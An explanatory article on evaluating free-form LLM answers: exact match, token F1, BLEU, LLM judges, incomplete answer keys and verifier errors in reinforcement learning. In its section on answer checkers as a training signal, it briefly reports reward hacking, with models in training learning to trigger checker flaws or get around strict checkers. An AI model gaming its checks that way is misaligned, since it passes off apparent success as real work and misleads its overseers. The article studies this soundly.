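# Evaluating free-form LLM answers without gold references: the cost and incompleteness of fixed answer keys

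## What is a gold reference, and how is an answer scored against it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually measure how well one performs by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and scoring its output with software. In most benchmarks, a script compares the model's output for each question with an answer that people wrote or approved before the test. That stored answer is the gold reference, or reference for short. The answer key is everything fixed in advance that determines whether an output counts as correct, including the references, the rules for matching text and, for programming tasks, the software tests that a submission has to pass.

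A key of this kind suits a question with one short, stable answer, but much of what people now ask of LLMs calls for free-form answers or the work of agents. A free-form answer is text that the model composes itself, rather than an option it picks from a list or a phrase it copies from a passage. An agent is a system in which a model works in steps, running commands or editing files and reading each result before choosing the next step. Whether a fixed key can be used to score such work depends on the details of the scoring, most of which can be illustrated with a single easy question.

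Suppose the question is "In what year did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" and the key holds one reference, "1995". One model answers "1995", another answers "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", and a third gives the same sentence with the year 1996. Any basketball fan would mark the first two right and the third wrong. The reference and the second answer come from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which lists the full sentence among the correct answers that string comparison rejects.

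### Exact match and token F1

The usual scoring rules come from reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a span, a stretch of text from the article. Crowdworkers had to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question, and a system under test had to choose a span from the same paragraph, so both drew on the same words. The dataset's designers saw it as an advantage that spans are "easier to evaluate than free-form answers". Researchers later used the same scoring for open-domain question answering, where a system gets a factual question but no paragraph to keep the wording of its answer close to that of the reference.

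Before any comparison, the script normalises both texts. In Hugging Face's *compute score*, a copy of the official SQuAD script on the model-sharing platform of that name, this takes four steps:

1. Put everything in lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation marks.
3. Remove the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to one space.

The script then splits the text at the spaces into tokens, which here are words. The second model's answer becomes the seven tokens "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995".

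Normalisation removes much harmless variation, but it is crude. It deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and no longer matches "s block". It also deletes decimal points, so "2.00" becomes "200" and matches two hundred. The "A" in "Vitamin A" is removed as an article. These errors matter little for phrases from Wikipedia but more for arithmetic, and mathematics benchmarks often use dedicated comparison programs instead.

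Exact match (EM) is a yes-or-no score on the normalised texts:

EM = 1 if the answer and the reference are identical, otherwise 0

Token F1 gives an answer partial credit for the tokens it shares with the reference, regardless of their order. A repeated token counts twice only if both texts repeat it.

precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

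F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if the texts share nothing

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. A model therefore cannot score well by surrounding the reference with many extra words, or by giving only one likely word from a long reference. When a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two additional answers for every question in their development and test sets, partly to make the scoring more robust.

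The three Jordan answers score as follows when the key holds the bare year, the full sentence, or both.

| Answer | Key: "1995" | Key: full sentence with 1995 | Key: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1995" | EM 1, F1 1 | EM 0, F1 0.25 | EM 1, F1 1 |
| Full sentence, 1995 | EM 0, F1 0.25 | EM 1, F1 1 | EM 1, F1 1 |
| Full sentence, 1996 | EM 0, F1 0 | EM 0, F1 0.86 | EM 0, F1 0.86 |

When a correct seven-token sentence is scored against the reference "1995", only one of its tokens is in the reference, so precision is 1/7. The sentence contains the whole reference, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25. The score is low only because the sentence is longer than the reference. In general, a correct answer of n tokens has an F1 of 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, so a correct 39-word answer scores 0.05. *SeSE* (2025), a method for estimating how uncertain a model is, drops F1 for this reason and uses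 an LLM to compare answers with the short references.

If the full sentence is the reference and the answer repeats it with the wrong year, six of the seven tokens in each match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 6/7, about 0.86. F1 weights every token equally, although only the year answers the question.

Turning these scores into verdicts requires a cut-off. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) uses an F1 of about 0.5 when comparing F1 with human verdicts. At that cut-off, the correct sentence fails against "1995" and the false one passes against the long reference. If the key includes both references, both sentences pass.

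Taking the maximum score over the references can penalize an answer for combining them. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) includes the question of who hosted *They Think It's All Over*, a British panel show, with two references, "Lee Mack" and "Nick Hancock". The answer "Nick Hancock, followed by Lee Mack" is more informative than either name alone. But "Nick Hancock" gets full marks, while the fuller answer gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.5, because the script compares it with one name at a time and treats the other name as surplus.

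A common looser rule is containment, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. It accepts the correct Jordan sentence, but it would also accept "not in 1995 but in 1996". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) still computes EM, token F1 and containment, all with the same normalisation, alongside its LLM-based graders.

Another remedy is to extract the answer before comparing it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked models to finish with "Final answer:" and used a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to extract what followed. When a model follows this format, only "1995" is compared with the reference, not the long sentence containing it. A model that doesn't follow the format can lose the point even if its answer is correct, so the score now partly measures format compliance. Even after extraction, the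 comparison can fail on answers that a grader should treat as equal, such as their example of "2.00" and "2$".

### Longer texts: BLEU and ROUGE

Two good translators rarely produce the same sentence, so exact match is useless for translations and summaries. BLEU, which IBM researchers invented in 2001 for machine translation, extends overlap from single words to runs of up to four. For each length it computes a precision, the share of the output's runs that also occur in a reference. It caps repeats, so output consisting of "the" seven times gets 2/7 against "the cat is on the mat" instead of 7/7. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that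 both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Like token F1, both scores can rate a wrong answer above a right one. With "the" left in, the Jordan sentence has eight words, and the version with the wrong year has precisions of 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5 against the right one, for a BLEU of 0.84. The correct answer "Jordan's comeback came in 1995" gets 0 in the basic form of BLEU because it shares no run of three words with that reference.

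The field had good reasons to adopt such measures all the same. Once the references exist, scoring costs almost nothing, and the same script gives the same number in every laboratory. People are slow and expensive by comparison. Shared scoring also made progress easy to follow. Rajpurkar and colleagues could report an F1 of 20% for a simple baseline, 51.0% for their own best model, 70.3% for another group's neural network a few months later, and 86.8% for humans, all on one scale. (The human figure comes from comparing one annotator's answer with another's, so some of the missing 13 points may be differences in where people began and ended a span.)

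### How to grade a grader

A scoring method is itself a kind of test, and researchers check it by having people mark the same answers. Suppose that people and an answer key both mark 100 answers, with these invented counts:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key accepts | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Key rejects | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 18 correct answers that the key rejects are false negatives, and the 3 incorrect answers that it accepts are false positives. Precision and recall here are calculated over verdicts, not over words as in token F1. The key's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 42/45, or 0.93. Its recall is 42/60, or 0.70. An answer key's recall is also called its coverage, meaning the share of models' actual correct answers that it accepts. The benchmark would report an accuracy of 45% for a model whose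 true accuracy is 60%. Such a gap can also change how models rank if the key rejects correct answers at different rates for different models, and it will tend to reject fewer from a terse model than from a talkative one.

Key and people agree on 79 answers of the 100. That sounds respectable, but two graders who handed out verdicts at random would agree on many answers as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

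κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.79, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. People accept 60% of answers and the key accepts 45%, so p_e is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.49. Kappa is then 0.30/0.51, about 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Badshah and colleagues measured kappa between 0.48 and 0.60 for exact match on two real datasets. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though the label is only a convention.

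The correction matters most for a lenient grader. If 95 answers in 100 are right and a grader accepts everything, raw agreement is 95% and kappa is 0. But when nearly all the answers fall in one class, kappa can be low even for a grader that makes few mistakes. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts and does not measure token overlap.

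Kappa is most useful for comparing string matching with its main alternative, the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) systematically studied judges that choose the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer. A reference-guided judge of either kind also receives a reference solution in its prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference-guided judges for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. An unaided judge has neither a reference nor a search tool. A search-augmented judge, such as the one in *SAGE*, retrieves evidence before it gives a verdict.

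A competent reference-guided judge can score the Jordan sentence correctly because it can recognise "1995" in any wording. The argument in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) relies on this ability. But such a judge replaces only the matching rule, so the evaluation still depends on the references and the assumptions that come with them.

### Three assumptions behind a fixed key

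Scoring against a fixed key assumes that the key lists every right answer. Even the key for the Jordan question is incomplete as the question is worded, because he came out of retirement a second time, in 2001, and a model that says so gets no credit. Kamalloo and colleagues found the same problem in a standard benchmark, where the references omit "Jicheng", a correct former name of Beijing. They also found questions with so many possible answers that a key was unlikely to list them all. One asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the key omitted the United States Postal Service, which is correct. A better judge only partly solves this problem. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents* notes that an LLM judge will still underrate a model when several different answers are right and the key contains only some of them.

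Scoring against a fixed list of answers also assumes that the list is correct and stays that way. Some references are wrong from the start. Kamalloo and colleagues cite a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose reference was "K'iche", although the correct answer was "Mestizos". Other references become outdated. "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" had one correct answer in February 2018 and another in May, and "Where is EMNLP this year?", about an annual conference on language processing, needs a new reference every year.

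Finally, scoring against reference answers works only if a grader can judge correctness from the final text. This is possible for a date, because the text is the whole answer, but an agent's closing message only reports on its work. Two agents can both finish with "The booking is cancelled" when only one has cancelled it. Comparing their messages with a reference would give both the same score, because the difference is in the state of the booking system and in the trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions that led to the message.

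## How often do exact match and F1 reject correct answers?

String matching can differ greatly from human judgment. In the best-known measurement, by Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match rejected 22% of one system's correct answers and 82% of another's. The systems date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated. The study is still worth describing in full because the researchers graded the same answers by string matching, with models and with humans, then categorized the reasons exact match had missed correct answers.

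The researchers ran 12 systems on 301 questions chosen at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google queries with short reference answers. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and gave a brief answer based on the passages they found. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and answered without searching. One was given only the question, while the other was also given 64 sample questions with their answers. Together the systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers marked every pair without knowing which system had written the answer, and they could use a search engine to check it. They disagreed on 202 pairs, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person settled these disagreements.

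The table shows four of the 12 systems, with scores in percent. EMDR² and DPR are two of the systems that searched Wikipedia. The last column is the difference between the human score and the EM score, as a share of the human score.

| System | EM | F1 | InstructGPT as grader | People | Correct answers that EM rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 82% |
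| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 27% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 22% |

Exact match ranked EMDR² first among the 12 systems and InstructGPT without examples last, 40 points behind. Human graders scored those two less than two points apart and ranked InstructGPT with examples first. Its 2.7-point lead over EMDR² could be luck, since there were only 301 questions, but the 59-point rise for InstructGPT without examples from exact match to human grading is too large to be luck.

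Kamalloo and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance. Against the human ranking, exact match had a tau of 0.23, meaning it ordered roughly six pairs in ten as people did, and F1 had a tau of 0.37. InstructGPT, used as a grader with the reference in its prompt, reached 0.75, or nearly nine pairs in ten.

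The model grader sometimes wrongly accepted long answers containing invented details. It accepted 30 such answers from InstructGPT that people had rejected, so it wrongly rated the version without examples higher. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of those answers.

### Failures of matching and failures of the key

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them as follows:

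| Cause | Share | Reference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" | "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List questions | 20.6% | Six strict nature reserves in the Philippines | Another such reserve |
| Granularity | 15.0% | "1960", for the 50th star on the US flag | "July 4, 1960" |
| Faulty data | about 14% | "K'iche", for Mexico's largest ethnic group | "Mestizos" |

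Answers with equivalent wording most often added or dropped a word or two, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all misses), put the reference in a full sentence, like the one about Michael Jordan (10.1%), or used a different form of a name (9.3%). Faulty data includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong references.

About 65% of the misses are answers that differ from the key only in wording or granularity, as when the key has "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and the model writes "B. R. Ambedkar". Better matching can fix the differences in wording and usually those in granularity. The other 35% come from faults in the key itself, such as the wrong reference "K'iche" or an incomplete list like the six reserves, and no matching method can fix those.

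The division is not exact. The researchers classed a question about when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished as a list question because it asks for two things, but the rejected answer, "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885", only rewords the reference, "between 1881 and 1885". A more direct test is to give better graders the same references and count the correct answers they still reject. InstructGPT reduced the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149, and GPT-4 reduced it to 137, so better matching recovered about 70% of them. Both graders fixed most of the errors caused by differences in wording and granularity. They did hardly better than exact match on faulty data, and they still rejected many correct answers to list questions.

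Datasets other than NQ-Open also contain wrong references. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets and discarded those with an incorrect reference, which left 161.

### Why long answers fare worst

The F1 of 2/(n + 1) for a correct answer of n tokens holds for one-word references. If the answer contains the whole of a reference with r tokens, the same calculation gives

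F1 = 2r / (n + r)

If an answer of n words contains all r words of the reference, its F1 is 2r/(n + r), which is at least 0.5 only when n is no more than 3r. References in Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, average about two words, so a correct answer can typically have about six words before its F1 falls below 0.5. Any words a chat model adds, including a restatement of the question, count toward that limit, and exact match allows no extra words at all.

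In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) collected 1,200 responses from four instruction-following models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. People judged 961 of the responses correct. Exact match rejected 78% of these correct responses, and F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 rejected 61%. Exact match accepted only one of the 239 responses that people judged wrong, so nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers.

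They also looked at 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, and found that 61% were simply more elaborate than the reference. One question asked for the theater where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". The model named the theater in a sentence that also gave the composer's name and the city. After normalisation the sentence has 20 tokens, so its F1 is 6/23, or 0.26. Another 11% answered open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", which have no single short answer.

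The penalty is larger for general chat models than for systems trained on the dataset, which learn the annotators' terse style along with the facts. Adlakha and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with FiD, a much smaller model trained for the task, on Natural Questions. FiD's EM was 46.6% and GPT-3.5's was 1.4%. But GPT-3.5 was ahead on token recall, which ignores extra words, by 58.0% to 54.5%, so most of the 45-point difference in EM came from style.

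### Regular expressions and "contains the answer"

If exact match rejects correct answers mostly because of their style, a looser rule might be enough and would cost far less than a model grader. For example, each reference could be written as a regular expression. The pattern "(July 4, )?1960" matches the year with or without the day. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on CuratedTREC, a set of 444 older questions whose references are already patterns. Seven systems gave 1,872 distinct answers, and pattern matching produced the same ranking of the systems as human judgment, except that it swapped the two versions of InstructGPT. Pattern matching understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open.

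That comparison makes the patterns look somewhat better than they would on unfiltered questions, because CuratedTREC had already excluded ambiguous and outdated ones. Even so, the patterns were strict enough to change which system ranked first. A hand-engineered system from 2002 scored 88.1% under the patterns, ahead of every modern model, but both versions of InstructGPT beat it when humans graded the answers.

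A "contains the answer" rule needs no patterns. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, applied it to four chat models on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, after filtering out questions with changing or plainly wrong answers. It gave GPT-4 an accuracy of 61.8%, against 78.8% from people. They also report how often the rule's verdicts agreed with the human ones, which is enough to work out both kinds of error:

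| Model | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 24% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 1% |
| Bing Chat | 20% | 8% |

Containment is thus much better than exact match for long answers, but it still rejects more than a fifth of the correct ones and accepts some wrong ones. Adlakha and colleagues prefer token recall. Over their 1,200 responses, its correlation with human judgment was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for strict containment, 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. A GPT-4 grader reached 0.67, so token recall does well for a rule that costs nothing to run.

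These rules accept hedged answers as well as denials such as "not in 1995 but in 1996". The answer "1959, 1960 or 1961" passes when the reference is "1960", and "14" passes when the reference is "4" if the rule compares characters. Token recall also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share tokens with the reference. The answer "July 4, 1959" has a recall of 2/3 against "July 4, 1960", although it is the date of the 49th star. In the human-graded sample, wrong responses averaged 0.23 on recall and only 0.10 on F1.

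Exact match can reject an answer for any extra word, whereas containment rules favor longer answers because each additional name is another chance to match the reference. The acceptance rates in the table above come from models that weren't tuned to exploit the rule. A developer who tuned a model to score well under containment could probably push them higher by training it to give several candidate answers.

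### Measurements on newer models

Model graders have improved a lot since 2023, while exact match (EM) and F1 have not changed. Ho and colleagues had eight open models answer their 161 questions and marked all 1,288 answers by hand. The average correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. Changing the F1 cut-off barely helped, as the best setting they tried, 0.3, gave a correlation of 0.45.

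None of the sampled answers from Llama 3.1 70B, a strong model, matched a reference exactly, so no correlation could be computed for exact match. Often the reference was a bare number and the model had added a unit, as in "38 years". On DROP, a dataset of questions about quantities, the same model scored 34.2% under exact match and 83.3% under the Qwen judge.

*VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, reports that exact match correlates with human scores at 0.37, F1 at 0.49 and a Gemini judge at 0.86. In one of its examples, the reference names the region that cyclones affect and the model lists the states in that region. The model's answer is correct and more detailed, but its exact match and F1 scores are both 0. The 0.37 correlation is consistent with the modest kappa values that Badshah and colleagues found for exact match.

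In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models encode but don't express, exact match accepted 669 sampled answers for one type of fact, and a model judge accepted 2,887 more. The researchers checked 135 of these by hand and found 95.5% of them correct. If that rate holds for the rest, exact match accepted only about one in five of the correct answers.

By contrast, *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, found correlations above 0.85 between human judgments of correctness and BLEU, ROUGE-L and a similar character-based measure, probably because many of the answers are names, which leave little room for rewording. However, these correlations are based on each system's average score, in which many errors on single answers cancel out. On single answers, model judges did better than the string measures, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. String overlap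 may therefore be adequate for ranking systems that answer with names in a similar style, but it is much less reliable for judging a particular answer or estimating how often a model is right.

Lists are at the other extreme, since a single variation anywhere makes the whole answer fail. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, describe a model that writes "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", changes the order and invents one entry. Exact match scores this answer zero, and ROUGE cannot distinguish the invented entry from the real ones. Their method splits both lists into items and uses word overlap to find the best one-to-one pairing. A model judge marks each pair, and unpaired items count as wrong. They found that asking a judge about the whole list at once agreed poorly with people, because a judge tends to approve a list when most of it looks plausible.

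### Answer checkers as a training signal

A false negative in a benchmark makes a model look worse than it is, and in training it can affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares each final answer with the reference. A match gets a reward of 1, anything else gets 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The program is usually a rule-based checker, which is more capable than exact match because it can parse formulas and, for example, treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

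Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after comparing 1,000 of them with human judgments. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on a harder dataset and more than 40% on general science questions. For instance, a checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. The checkers rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, partly because only strong models solve the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

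*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that one checker had marked wrong. Two model graders agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5% of the rejected responses, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The most frequent cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

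Many of the remaining causes are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error and no human grader was needed. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half the cases. For that library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real models don't produce these variants at the same rates, so the percentages are a poor guide to any one benchmark score. They do show that a math score depends on checker settings that papers seldom report.

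Xin also found that one checker accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. When the correct answer is 10,000 or more, the checker accepts any answer that is off by one. For example, it accepts 10,001 for 10,000 but rejects 5,001 for 5,000.

Rule-based checkers can be close to useless outside mathematics. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. The popular checker math-verify scored 85.6% on numbers and 51.6% on free-form text. It was not built for free-form text, but a training pipeline that mixes subjects will contain plenty of it. The best model judge scored over 91% on the same responses.

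How much the lost rewards matter depends on how training uses them. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and only one is correct. That solution should get a large positive advantage, but if the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0, all the advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. False negatives therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker rejected every solution for 50% of the problems, while the model graders did so for only 35%.

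Rejecting correct answers during training moderately lowers the finished model's scores. Huang and colleagues added a small model that rechecked every rejected answer. This raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a similar gain, from 51.8% to 54.5%, when Xu and colleagues repaired false negatives in their experiments. Models can also learn to work around a strict checker. In one experiment the review describes, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese.

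False positives can do much more harm, because a model in training may learn to trigger them. In another experiment from the review, researchers made a checker accept any response containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem without planting a flaw when they fine-tuned their second-opinion model. It became better at judging a fixed set of answers, but the model in training learned to produce patterns that the second-opinion model wrongly accepted. This is a good reason to keep a strict rule as the first check in training, even if it rejects many correct answers.

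## Can the list of acceptable answers be made complete?

If an answer key lacks right answers, the obvious remedy is to add them, but how far that can go depends on what is missing. Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, use the example "When did You Don't Know Jack come out?" A video game of that name came out in 1995, a Facebook version in 2012 and a film on April 24, 2010. A key that contains only the film's date lacks both other wordings of that date, such as "24 April 2010", and other right answers, such as "1995".

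### Different wordings of one answer

Suppose a reply has ten places where the writer can independently choose among three phrasings. The reply then has 3^10 = 59,049 forms, all with the same meaning. With 15 such places, it has more than 14 million.

In real text, word choices constrain one another. Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, give the example of "a new regulation" in Czech, where a different noun for "regulation" can require a different ending on "new". Even with such constraints, their dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), holds 15,431,447 translations of 50 English sentences, or about 300,000 per sentence.

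A key can store this many forms compactly by listing three options for each of ten slots, but omissions compound across the slots. If each slot actually has four good phrasings and writers use them equally often, a key that lists three covers (3/4)^10, or 5.6%, of their replies. Even if the missing phrasing appears only 5% of the time in each slot, the key covers only 0.95^10, or 60%.

Translation researchers have tried to list every acceptable translation of a sentence. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had annotators type alternatives for short phrases, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", and combine these into longer phrases. Software stored the result as a network in which every path is one English translation. They did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, and each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence. The annotators' combined networks held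 more than 20 billion translations of a typical sentence.

The networks still lacked many translations that other people had produced independently. Turning one of those into the closest translation in the network took edits averaging 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or another spelling of a name.

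Dreyer and Marcu still got good results from the networks because they counted the fewest edits needed to turn a translation into some path in the network, instead of requiring an exact match. A missing "of" therefore adds only one edit. Their score ranked five translation systems in the same order as human judges did, while BLEU and two other standard measures did not.

In the Czech project, two translators worked separately on 25 of the sentences, and on average their sets of translations overlapped by only 4.4%. Bojar and colleagues then measured how well BLEU scores correlated with human rankings of translation systems. The correlation rose from 0.47 with one reference for each of the 50 sentences to 0.78 with up to 50,000 references per sentence, though it barely rose after about 5,000.

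Most of that gain could be had with less work. One ordinary reference for each of 3,003 sentences gave 0.69. A single reference for each of the original 50 sentences gave 0.72 when it was a machine translation that a person had corrected. Such a reference works well because it resembles the systems' output, but it may favor systems similar to the one that produced the original translation. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024), a small study of one language pair, found that averaging over several references helped most, with diminishing returns after seven. So a modest number of references may be enough to compare translation systems, even if they cover a tiny share of the possible translations.

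### Different answers that are all right

Factual questions can have several right answers, but usually a limited number, whereas advice, explanations and plans have no such limit. Suppose there are 20 sound suggestions for the question "How can I sleep better before an exam?" A reply that gives five of them can choose them in 15,504 ways, ignoring order and wording. Nobody can show that the list of 20 is complete, because the next reply may contain a sound suggestion that whoever wrote the key never thought of. Similarly, a reply may explain something with a new analogy or fix a bug in a way that the key doesn't include.

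Even for factual questions, people find it hard to list everything. AmbigQA is a dataset of Google queries for which annotators recorded as many valid answers as they could find, about two per question on average. Shao and Huang ran their question-answering system on 2,002 of the questions, and the key marked 1,323 of its predictions wrong. They checked 25 of these by hand:

| What the check found | Predictions | Share |
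|---|---|---|
| Right, but worded differently from the key | 13 | 52% |
| Right, but missing from the key | 7 | 28% |
| Wrong | 5 | 20% |

So 80% of the 25 sampled predictions that had been marked wrong were right. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%, and the researchers were judging their own system. But the correction is large even at the low end of that range. The system's accuracy was 61% by the key, and it rises to 92% if 80% of the rejected predictions were right, or to 84% if 59% were.

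Gaps in the key may also have affected training. The system often rejected listed answers even when it had found straightforward evidence for them. Shao and Huang suspect that it learned this from training questions where annotators had missed a valid answer, so a well-supported answer was treated as wrong.

### How an incomplete key changes scores and rankings

The effect on a benchmark score follows from three quantities. Let a be the model's true accuracy, c the key's coverage of that model's correct answers, and f the share of its incorrect answers that the key accepts. The key awards points for the correct answers it recognizes and the incorrect ones it lets through:

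measured score = a × c + (1 − a) × f

For the invented key that marked 100 answers, this gives 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.45.

If c and f are the same for two models and c is larger than f, the key ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them to (c − f) times its true size. With coverage of 0.60 and no false acceptances, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6 points.

The order can reverse when coverage differs between the models. Here f is 0 for both:

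| Model | True accuracy | Coverage | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.60 | 48.0% |
| B | 70% | 0.75 | 52.5% |

B overtakes A whenever the ratio of B's coverage to A's is larger than the ratio of A's accuracy to B's. Here those ratios are 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, and 80/70, or about 1.14. The error is systematic, so adding more questions of the same kind only measures the wrong ranking more precisely. Coverage can differ even more between real systems. In the regrading of NQ-Open, exact match's coverage ranged from 0.18 for one system to 0.78 for another.

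Automatic scores and human judgment can also rank systems differently for reasons other than missing reference answers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had people hold conversations with four question-answering systems about passages of text and mark the answers. On the standard test, a system called GraphFlow had beaten a simpler one based on the language model BERT, with an F1 of 64.9 to 63.2. People accepted more of the BERT system's answers, 82.6% compared with 81.0% for GraphFlow. But these people had asked their own questions, including many that the passage couldn't answer. On answerable questions alone, GraphFlow led on both measures, by 66.6 to 61.8 in F1 and by 83.2% to 75.9% in human marks. The reversal therefore probably has more to do with how the systems handled unanswerable questions than with missing references.

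The same study shows another problem with using a fixed key in conversations, where the recorded questions follow on from the reference answers. Li and colleagues replaced the reference answers in 100 recorded conversations with the best system's answers and found that 23% of the questions became invalid. In the largest group of invalid questions, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. In 37% of that group, this happened because the system had given a different but correct answer to an earlier open question.

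### Building the key from what systems return

Search researchers faced the problem of incomplete keys long before LLMs. To test a search engine, they need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents for every query. They therefore use pooling, in which several systems search the collection and the top results from each, often the first 100, go into a shared pool. People judge every document in the pool, and any document outside it counts as irrelevant. The key covers what the participating systems returned, and nobody tries to list every relevant document in advance.

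The risk falls on systems that were not part of the pool. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, studied a collection of about a million news articles, with a pool built from 50 sets of search results. One system built its queries from documents that people had marked relevant in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool, 405 were relevant ones that no other system had found. It scored 0.266 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would have scored 0.202 for the same results if it had not contributed to the pool. The other systems mostly returned documents containing the words of the query. As collections grow, such documents fill the pool and crowd out relevant ones that use other words.

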